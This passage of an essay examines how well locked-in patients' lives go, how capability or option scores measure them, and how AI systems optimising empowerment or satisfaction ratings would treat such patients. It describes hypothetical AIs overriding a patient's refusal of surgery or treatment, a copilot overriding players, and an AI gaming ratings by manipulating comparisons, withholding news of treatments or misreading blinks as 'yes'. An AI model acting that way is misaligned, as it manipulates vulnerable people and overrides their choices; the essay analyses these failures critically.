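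How a low score is used also matters. If it marks a claim to help, the person with the lowest score has priority. Under the EQ-5D tariff, a low value instead counts against paying to keep the patient alive. A score used to show that someone is owed more must not end up in a calculation where it lowers the value placed on their years.

The defence works best for a short list of important capabilities. It is easy to believe that a society owes a locked-in patient a way to report pain, talk to family and leave the house, but much harder to believe that it owes 28 further options the patient will never want, although those could account for most of an option score. The entitlement is also to an opportunity, which capability theorists would generally let people decline, so the man who turned down an eye tracker still had a claim to be offered it.

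These claims also depend on how broadly the list is worded. If it includes "moving about", patients who get around in electric wheelchairs already have that capability, but if it includes "walking", they all lack it and seem to have a claim to something that no society can provide. Broad wording fits the evidence that people can live well in unusual ways. But a government could use it to declare that a patient with a letter board can already communicate and needs nothing more. To prevent that, the list would have to specify how quickly, reliably and privately a person must be able to do these things.

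Finally, a theory of entitlement needs a way to compare the claims of a contented patient and a miserable person who can do far more. If a severely depressed man and a contented locked-in woman both need the same carer's time, her lower capacity score does not obviously give her the stronger claim. Some political philosophers think public policy should be concerned with opportunities rather than overall well-being, which would favour her. That position needs its own argument, because the fact that satisfaction can be misleading does not establish that misery is irrelevant.

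### Why it would be wrong to cause locked-in syndrome

Even if locked-in people were on average as content as everyone else, it would still be gravely wrong to make someone locked in. The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu use this kind of judgement against the mere-difference view of disability in general. If disability were only a difference, they argue, then in a society free of prejudice it would be acceptable to cause it or to leave it uncured.

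Barnes has several ways to explain why causing a disability is wrong without assuming that disability is bad. One is that the transition itself is harmful. Becoming locked in usually means intensive care, a high risk of death and weeks or months before anyone sets up a reliable way to communicate. These harms are more than enough to make causing the condition terribly wrong in practice, whatever happens later.

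To test whether transition costs are the whole explanation, suppose a drug painlessly paralyses a woman in her sleep, and she wakes up contented, skilled with an eye tracker and surrounded by good carers. She faces no transition costs, but giving her the drug still seems very wrong. A cure would also have transition costs, because a long-term patient would have to relearn movement and rebuild a way of life, so these costs alone would be a reason against curing anyone.

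Consent explains why nobody may give the sleeping woman the drug, and why a surgeon may not put an implant into an unwilling patient, even if it would greatly increase what the patient could do. But consent doesn't explain how serious the wrong is. Dyeing the woman's hair while she slept would also violate her consent, yet it would be trivial by comparison. The difference must come from what the drug takes from her.

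Consent is even less help when the patient cannot be asked. Suppose a doctor finds an unconscious woman with a clot that will leave her locked in unless the doctor removes it, and that, again, she would wake up contented either way. Almost everyone would say that the doctor must remove the clot. We could explain this by saying that she would have wanted it, which is very likely true, but that explanation works only if the desires she had beforehand still count after she has lost them. Unlike the adult who grew out of wanting ice cream, she would not have given up those desires herself.

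If options are valuable in themselves, she would be worse off because she would lose the power to speak, write, embrace someone or walk out of a room, and her contentment would not make up for that loss. This also explains why the drug is so much worse than the hair dye, and why a cure is normally a benefit. Of the three explanations, only this one needs a capacity-based measure, since transition costs can be expressed as suffering and lost time, and consent depends on what she agreed to.

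Comparing these two futures for one woman requires only a very modest measure, because in the healthy future she could do almost everything she could do in the other, and much more. No one has to count her options in bits or compare her with anyone else. So the example supports the gain claim without supporting the level claim. A simple count would also be inadequate, since banning her from a thousand shops she would never visit removes many options but does her little harm, while taking away her voice does her a great deal.

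Options may also matter as insurance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls **welfare security**. People with fewer ways to reach a good may need more effort or luck to reach it, and are at greater risk of losing it. A patient who is happy today but depends on one carer and one letter board could be isolated next month. In real life this risk is a strong reason not to take abilities away, and assessing it requires an estimate of what the person is likely to need, as Kreps's account does. But insurance cannot explain the imaginary case if the woman's contentment is guaranteed for life.

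Philosophers disagree about how much to trust reactions to a case this artificial. Barnes suspects that people think it wrong to cause disability because they already believe disability is bad, so their reaction would not be independent evidence that it is. She denies having accused her opponents of begging the question, but thinks that appealing to this belief without support does not advance the debate. Kahane and Savulescu reply that testing a view against extreme cases is a standard and legitimate method. *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* and *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* both conclude that Barnes has not answered the objection. The second paper also argues that, in a number of cases, transition costs and a principle of non-interference do not explain why causing disability is wrong.

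Barnes also denies that causing disability must always be wrong for the same reason, and she seems right. A real assault that left someone locked in would cause great suffering, create a serious risk of lasting misery and violate the person's consent, and any one of these would be enough to condemn it. Only the imaginary drug isolates the value of options, and most people judging that case have never been locked in. The willingness of some colostomy patients to give up part of their lives for a cure is better evidence that lost abilities matter, because these patients know the condition from experience and are already content.

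## What the evidence implies for AI objectives

Contented people can still have good reason to want a lost ability back, so an AI that ignored their options would serve them badly. Acting only on an option score can also serve them badly, in ways that depend on the decision being made. The three illustrative decisions below concern a locked-in woman who can reach four goals by blinking, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. Her goal-attainment power is 1.70 bits.

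### Dividing help between two people

Suppose an AI can give one extra bit either to her or to a man who can reach 32 goals and scores 4.70. If the AI adds up everyone's bits, it has no reason to prefer her, because the total rises by one either way. Each extra bit doubles the number of goals a person can reach, so this rule treats four new goals for her as equal to 32 new goals for him.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that favours whoever has least:

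P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone affected, I is each person's individual power, and ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the least powerful. Each person's term shrinks as their power grows. With ξ = 1, the woman's term is 0.31, the man's is 0.04 and P is 1.53. An extra bit of power raises P by 0.85 if it goes to her and by 0.08 if it goes to him.

Even unlimited power for him would raise P by only 0.17, less than the AI could achieve by giving her a fifth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham intend this result. One of their axioms is that some losses of power are so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. They concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

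That defence fits the evidence better than assuming she must be unhappy. A right to basic communication could justify putting her first if the extra bit lets her report pain, but hardly if it gives her four more radio stations while his is a treatment that would let him leave the house. The formula favours her by about ten to one in both cases.

### An operation she does not want

Suppose she does not want an operation that would either raise her score to 4.70 bits or kill her, which scores 0. A plain maximiser compares her present score with the average score after the operation. Heitzig and Potham's AI is more cautious because its formula gives bad outcomes extra weight. In a one-step version with every caution setting at 1, it averages 2^(−score) over the possible outcomes and converts the result back into bits.

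| Choice | Plain average (bits) | Cautious score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her as she is | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Operate, 20% risk of death | 3.76 | 2.11 |
| Operate, 40% risk of death | 2.82 | 1.24 |

The plain maximiser operates at any risk below about 64 per cent, so it operates in both cases. The cautious AI's limit is about 28 per cent, so it declines at 40 per cent but operates at 20. Caution lowers the risk the AI will take with her life, but neither calculation includes her own view.

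A defender of the formula could add "avoid the operation" to her list of goals. With five goals, her present score is 2.02 bits. The cautious AI would still operate at a 20 per cent risk, because operating scores 2.11. Her refusal should decide whether the AI operates, but the formula counts it as just one more goal.

Heitzig and Potham's AI would have some reason to consult her. They show that it would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting on an order, especially if the action is irreversible. In their example, a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and the AI waits for an order and one confirmation. It would also commit in advance to certain responses, because people can reach more goals when they can predict what it will do. But these incentives protect her choice only as far as protecting it raises the score.

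Another patient with the same score of 1.70 bits might accept a 20 per cent risk of death. Many dialysis patients, after all, would give up years of life for working kidneys. An AI given only the score must treat the two patients alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. This is strong evidence against the choice claim, regardless of how happy either patient is.

### Refusing treatment

In the third decision, the woman has pneumonia and refuses treatment that would probably save her. If she dies, her score falls to 0, so an AI that maximises the score has a reason to override her refusal or persuade her to change her mind.

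*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) proposes an AI of this general kind. Cannell argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values, because knowledge, wealth, health and influence are useful for almost any long-term aim. An AI that increases these for people helps them whatever they want. The "almost" in his title allows for short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, which use resources without adding to anyone's power. For those, he thinks the AI would have to learn what people like.

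A commenter called JenniferRM asked what this AI would do if, after 500 years of a full life, she no longer consented to be alive. Cannell replied that an AI concerned only with her empowerment would never want her to give up, though by then she might be powerful enough for its wishes not to matter. He added that an AI concerned with humanity's total power might accept some suicides. Another commenter thought the problem was more general, because people often want to commit to things that close off options, such as boarding a deep-sea submarine as a tourist or being tied to a tree in a protest.

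Cannell answers that any fully successful method of aligning AI with human values would prevent suicide, so he counts the case as support for empowerment. He imagines a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted the AI to step in, and even after it he would probably accept a cure. Cannell also argues that most people would rather others did not kill themselves, and that an AI serving everyone would give weight to that preference.

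The example is persuasive when a wish to die comes from a treatable illness, but it is a much weaker reason to override someone who refuses treatment. The refusal may express a long-held view about which treatments are worth having, so there may be no earlier self who would have wanted the AI to intervene. Half the happy patients in the 2008 French survey did not want resuscitation either. The option score cannot distinguish the person who refuses treatment from Bob, because it is 0 for both if they die.

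Cannell's argument also relies on a long future, because he expects different aims to call for the same accumulation of power only when people plan far enough ahead. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that an empowering AI would have him gather resources and never use them. Cannell agreed that a long-term outlook favours saving, and suggested adjusting how heavily the AI discounts the future. A patient with advanced ALS may have a year or two left, and may want to spend her savings and most of her energy on one trip with her family. The AI would need information about the trip to set the discount correctly for her.

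### Experiments with empowering assistants

One of Cannell's critics also cited an experiment in which Du and colleagues, who ran the simulation with blocks, tested a copilot for Lunar Lander. In this video game, the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land between two flags, which the copilot could not see. The researchers trained one version of the copilot only on the game's own rewards, such as those for landing in the right place. A second version also earned a small bonus for being in positions from which ten random sequences of moves would take the craft to widely scattered places. The bonus stood in for empowerment, which takes too long to calculate during a game.

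Twenty people played 50 rounds with each version. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it, mainly because the copilot learned from the bonus to slow and steady the craft. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and keep the craft hovering, because a craft that has landed can reach fewer places.

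Cannell blames a badly chosen setting and a very short game. He argues that if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing, maximising the pilot's options would mean landing safely. That is plausible, but the researchers could tell that the setting was bad only because they knew the players wanted to land.

This study also came closest to testing users with very few actions. One simulated pilot did nothing at all, and another could only steer left and right. Neither ever landed without a copilot. With the ordinary copilot, they landed in 5.9 and 2.8 per cent of rounds respectively, and with the bonus version in 9.7 and 10.8 per cent. The improvement for the pilot who did nothing cannot reflect greater control, because that pilot had none. The bonus measured how far the craft could travel, regardless of who was steering. A designer would make the same mistake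 by measuring how far a wheelchair can go without checking whether the patient can direct it.

Du and colleagues asked the human players whether they had enough control. On a seven-point scale, the players gave an average of 4.7 for the bonus version and 3.6 for the other, a difference that was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. The players agreed more clearly that the bonus version made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that they gave up some sideways control in return for stability.

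An assistant can improve a person's performance while reducing their control. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people played a game in which they landed at the target 14 per cent of the time alone and 68 per cent of the time with a conventional copilot, which also reduced their autonomy. They preferred a different copilot, which intervened selectively, for ease of use, control and autonomy. This shows why success rate alone is a poor measure of an assistant, although the study did not test an empowerment objective.

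Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained coding assistants to fill in only what a programmer was very likely to type next, and then stop. Predictable typing carries little information, so an assistant that takes it over leaves the important choices to the programmer. Training required only finished programs and a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code was, so nobody had to rate the suggestions.

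In a test with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions were nearly twice as long. The programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of this assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and they deleted less of what they accepted from this assistant. This is encouraging, but the participants worked on short programming puzzles, and they may have preferred this assistant partly because its suggestions were shorter.

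A locked-in patient might gain more than a programmer from such an assistant, because every letter takes effort and some carers already finish patients' words. Mistakes would also be worse for the patient, because a programmer can delete a wrong line in a second, while someone who selects letters by blinking may let a wrong sentence stand. Ellis and colleagues asked which assistant people would enjoy using. That is a sensible question about a coding tool, but it is much narrower than whether a patient's life has improved.

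A test of whether an assistant supports agency can also build in assumptions about the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes conversations in which a simulated user, usually a student, asks for guidance but not the answer, and a chatbot scores well if it helps without revealing it. This respects the student's request, but withholding answers as a general rule would suit many locked-in patients badly, because someone who needs several minutes to spell a question may want the answer immediately.

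The AI may also be helping someone other than the patient. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in 400 small simulated grids. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions had less influence than they would have had alongside an assistant that moved at random. An assistant that raised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49 to 96 per cent, with the highest figure when it could freeze the bystander for a few moments.

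In one layout, the bystander started the game trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because freeing the bystander did not help the user. A locked-in patient could be in the same position on a ward where the hospital had trained a robot to help the nurses.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did worse at reaching goals. Including everyone in the objective helps, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each person.

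These people were all simulated, as were those in the learning experiment that Heitzig and Potham ran on a grid in 2025 with an earlier version of their objective. Research on equipment for paralysed people is closer to real use. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a system for people who are severely paralysed and unable to speak. The user selects an object by looking at it through a headset and chooses an action by imagining a movement, and a robot arm carries out the action. Users completed nearly every task and reported a low workload. They could achieve a lot with just these two signals, but someone in the complete locked-in state could not select anything by gaze.

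None of these experiments gave a locked-in person an assistant trained to raise empowerment, and none measured how users felt their lives were going. The evidence for such assistants therefore comes from games, grids and programming, where the user's aim is usually clear and mistakes do little harm.

### If the AI were rewarded for good ratings

If a designer instead rewarded the AI for raising people's self-assessments, the AI could find ways to raise them without improving anyone's life. Patients' ratings are much better evidence of how they are doing than strangers' guesses, but they are good evidence partly because nobody has been trying hard to raise them.

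An AI could raise a patient's rating of his life without improving the life by changing what he compares it with. On the ACSA, which runs from −5 (the worst period of the patient's life) to +5 (the best), a man whose well-being is 6, with a best period of 10 and a worst of 0, rates his life at +1. If an AI persuades him over months of conversation that his best period was only an 8, he will rate the same life at +2.5.

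The AI could also lower his expectations by keeping things from him. In the colostomy study, patients with no hope of a reversal became more satisfied than those still waiting for one. If the same is true of paralysis, an AI rewarded for ratings would have a reason not to mention a promising implant trial.

An AI that looked only at patients' ratings might also leave people without equipment they need. Many of the Polish ALS patients were content without eye trackers, so their ratings would give it little reason to provide them. It might even expect eye trackers to lower the ratings, since some patients who regained communication have used it to report depression.

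Locked-in patients are especially exposed, because the AI may control the device through which they answer. Suppose half the patients in a group would answer "no" when asked if they are satisfied, and one blink in five is unclear. If the AI learns to read every unclear blink as "yes", the recorded share of satisfied patients rises from 50 to 60 per cent. With predictive text, a tired patient may accept "I'm fine" because spelling anything else would take five minutes. An AI judged by the average rating of those who answer also scores higher whenever an unhappy patient stops answering.

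Some evidence suggests that people approve of AI behaviour that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. Those involving false beliefs, the most common type, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

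In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. A model that Anthropic had trained to judge whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes rated the more disempowering response higher. Some users acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, and most of them expressed continued belief, not regret, so a developer relying on their approval would not have detected the problem.

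Giving a chatbot a thumbs-up is very different from rating one's whole life, and the researchers acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. The finding is still a reason for caution. Ellis and colleagues give another by citing earlier work suggesting that training on human feedback may lead to manipulation. The danger remains when an AI is guided by option scores, and Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people reach more goals.

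Sharma and colleagues define empowerment in a way that avoids some of these problems. They argue that a prisoner, a millionaire or a seriously ill patient can be empowered within their own situation if they understand it, judge by their own values and act on them. A locked-in woman who knows her prognosis and whose carers do as she asks could meet this standard with 1.70 bits. An AI that misled her would disempower her even if her ratings rose. The definition is less useful for deciding whether to find her an eye tracker, because it deliberately leaves aside how far the world meets a person's wishes.

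### Comparing the remedies

An AI can avoid many of these failures if it knows more about what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise that gives more weight to likely goals. This would change the AI's choice between a 4-item and a 19-item menu for the patient, where the 19-item menu has the higher plain score. If there is a 95 per cent chance that she wants one of the original four items, she gets what she wants about 83 per cent of the time with the short menu and 53 per cent with the long one, so an AI that used these weights would keep the short menu.

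Weighting a patient's options by how much she values them matches the evidence that patients value some options highly and others not at all. But if the AI bases the weights only on what she asks for today, it may never offer something she has stopped asking for because she could not have it. It should also give some weight to goals she has not mentioned, and tell her from time to time what has become possible.

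An assistance game goes further by having the AI start out unsure of the person's preferences and try to satisfy them as it learns them. Learning is slow with a patient who can only blink. At about half a bit per answer, the AI would need more than nine yes/no questions on average to reliably identify one of 32 equally likely goals. Knowing what the patient usually wants would reduce that number.

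In the study by Du and colleagues, an AI that was confident but wrong about the person's goal could leave the true destination blocked. They suggest combining the two approaches, so that the AI helps with the goal it has inferred but returns to increasing the person's options when the person appears stuck. In their simulation, this would have moved the block off the true destination. An assistance game can also handle the unwanted operation if the AI takes the woman's "no" as strong evidence of what she wants. The AI could still go wrong if it had learned to dismiss refusals from disabled people as adaptive preferences.

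Another possibility is to guarantee everyone a minimum instead of maximising. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that would forbid the AI to let people's combined power fall below its starting level while it pursued some other aim. They warn that sometimes no action may satisfy the rule. An ALS patient who is losing her eye movements, for example, will lose options whatever the AI does. The starting level is also too low a minimum for a woman with 1.70 bits, since it would guarantee her only what she already has.

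A short list of guaranteed abilities, such as reporting pain and calling reliably for help, would fit the evidence better. Once the locked-in woman had every ability on the list, the AI would have no reason to push her to have an operation for the sake of 28 goals she does not hold. If she lacked an ability on the list that only the operation could provide, the AI would again recommend the operation, so she also needs a right to refuse.

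JenniferRM's rule was that a powerful AI should never act on a person without permission. This rule would settle the second decision immediately and the third once it was clear what the woman wanted. It need not oblige the AI to do everything a person asks, because refusing a treatment is different from requesting help to die. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes a set of measures of whether an AI preserves a user's agency, including whether it accepts refusals and how much control users feel they have. It recommends reporting several results instead of a single score.

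Establishing that a locked-in patient's refusal is real takes work. If staff misread one answer in ten at random, asking five times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to below 1 per cent. Repetition does not help if staff have confused the signals for "yes" and "no", so they should also ask questions whose answers they already know. Someone newly paralysed may not yet know what life with good equipment is like, and patients' wishes about resuscitation changed over six years in the French follow-up, so staff should explain the alternatives and ask again later. But an AI could also wear a patient down by asking repeatedly, so its reward should not depend on which answer the patient gives.

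A right to refuse does not help when someone cannot answer at all, so the AI then has to rely on what the person said earlier and on people who know them well. The right also does not help the AI divide resources. In the first decision, the guaranteed minimum would put the woman first if she had no reliable way to report pain. If both people already had the minimum, the AI would need to ask how much each wanted what it could provide.

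Self-assessments would still help researchers find out whether any of this was working. Researchers should collect them through a channel the AI does not control and keep them out of its reward. If ratings fell after a patient received a new device, researchers could find out whether the device had made life worse or had let the patient report something that was already wrong.

### What developers tell their models

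Leading developers already ask their models to consider both agency and well-being. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* includes human agency and care among them, but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Within OpenAI's limits, a model should serve what people value and usually treat their instructions as the best indication of what that is.

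In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to respect users' autonomy and to care about their long-term well-being. These aims can conflict when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves. Anthropic thinks Claude should generally lean towards autonomy in such cases.

Neither company tells its models to maximise a count of options or a satisfaction rating. Under either document, the woman's objection to the operation would carry far more weight than it does in the formulas. But a model may not behave as its developer intends. Users gave higher approval to disempowering conversations, which shows how training on their reactions could push a model away from those intentions. Both companies write mainly for models that receive instructions in words. A system that takes instructions from blinks would need its own procedure for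 making sure that it had understood them.
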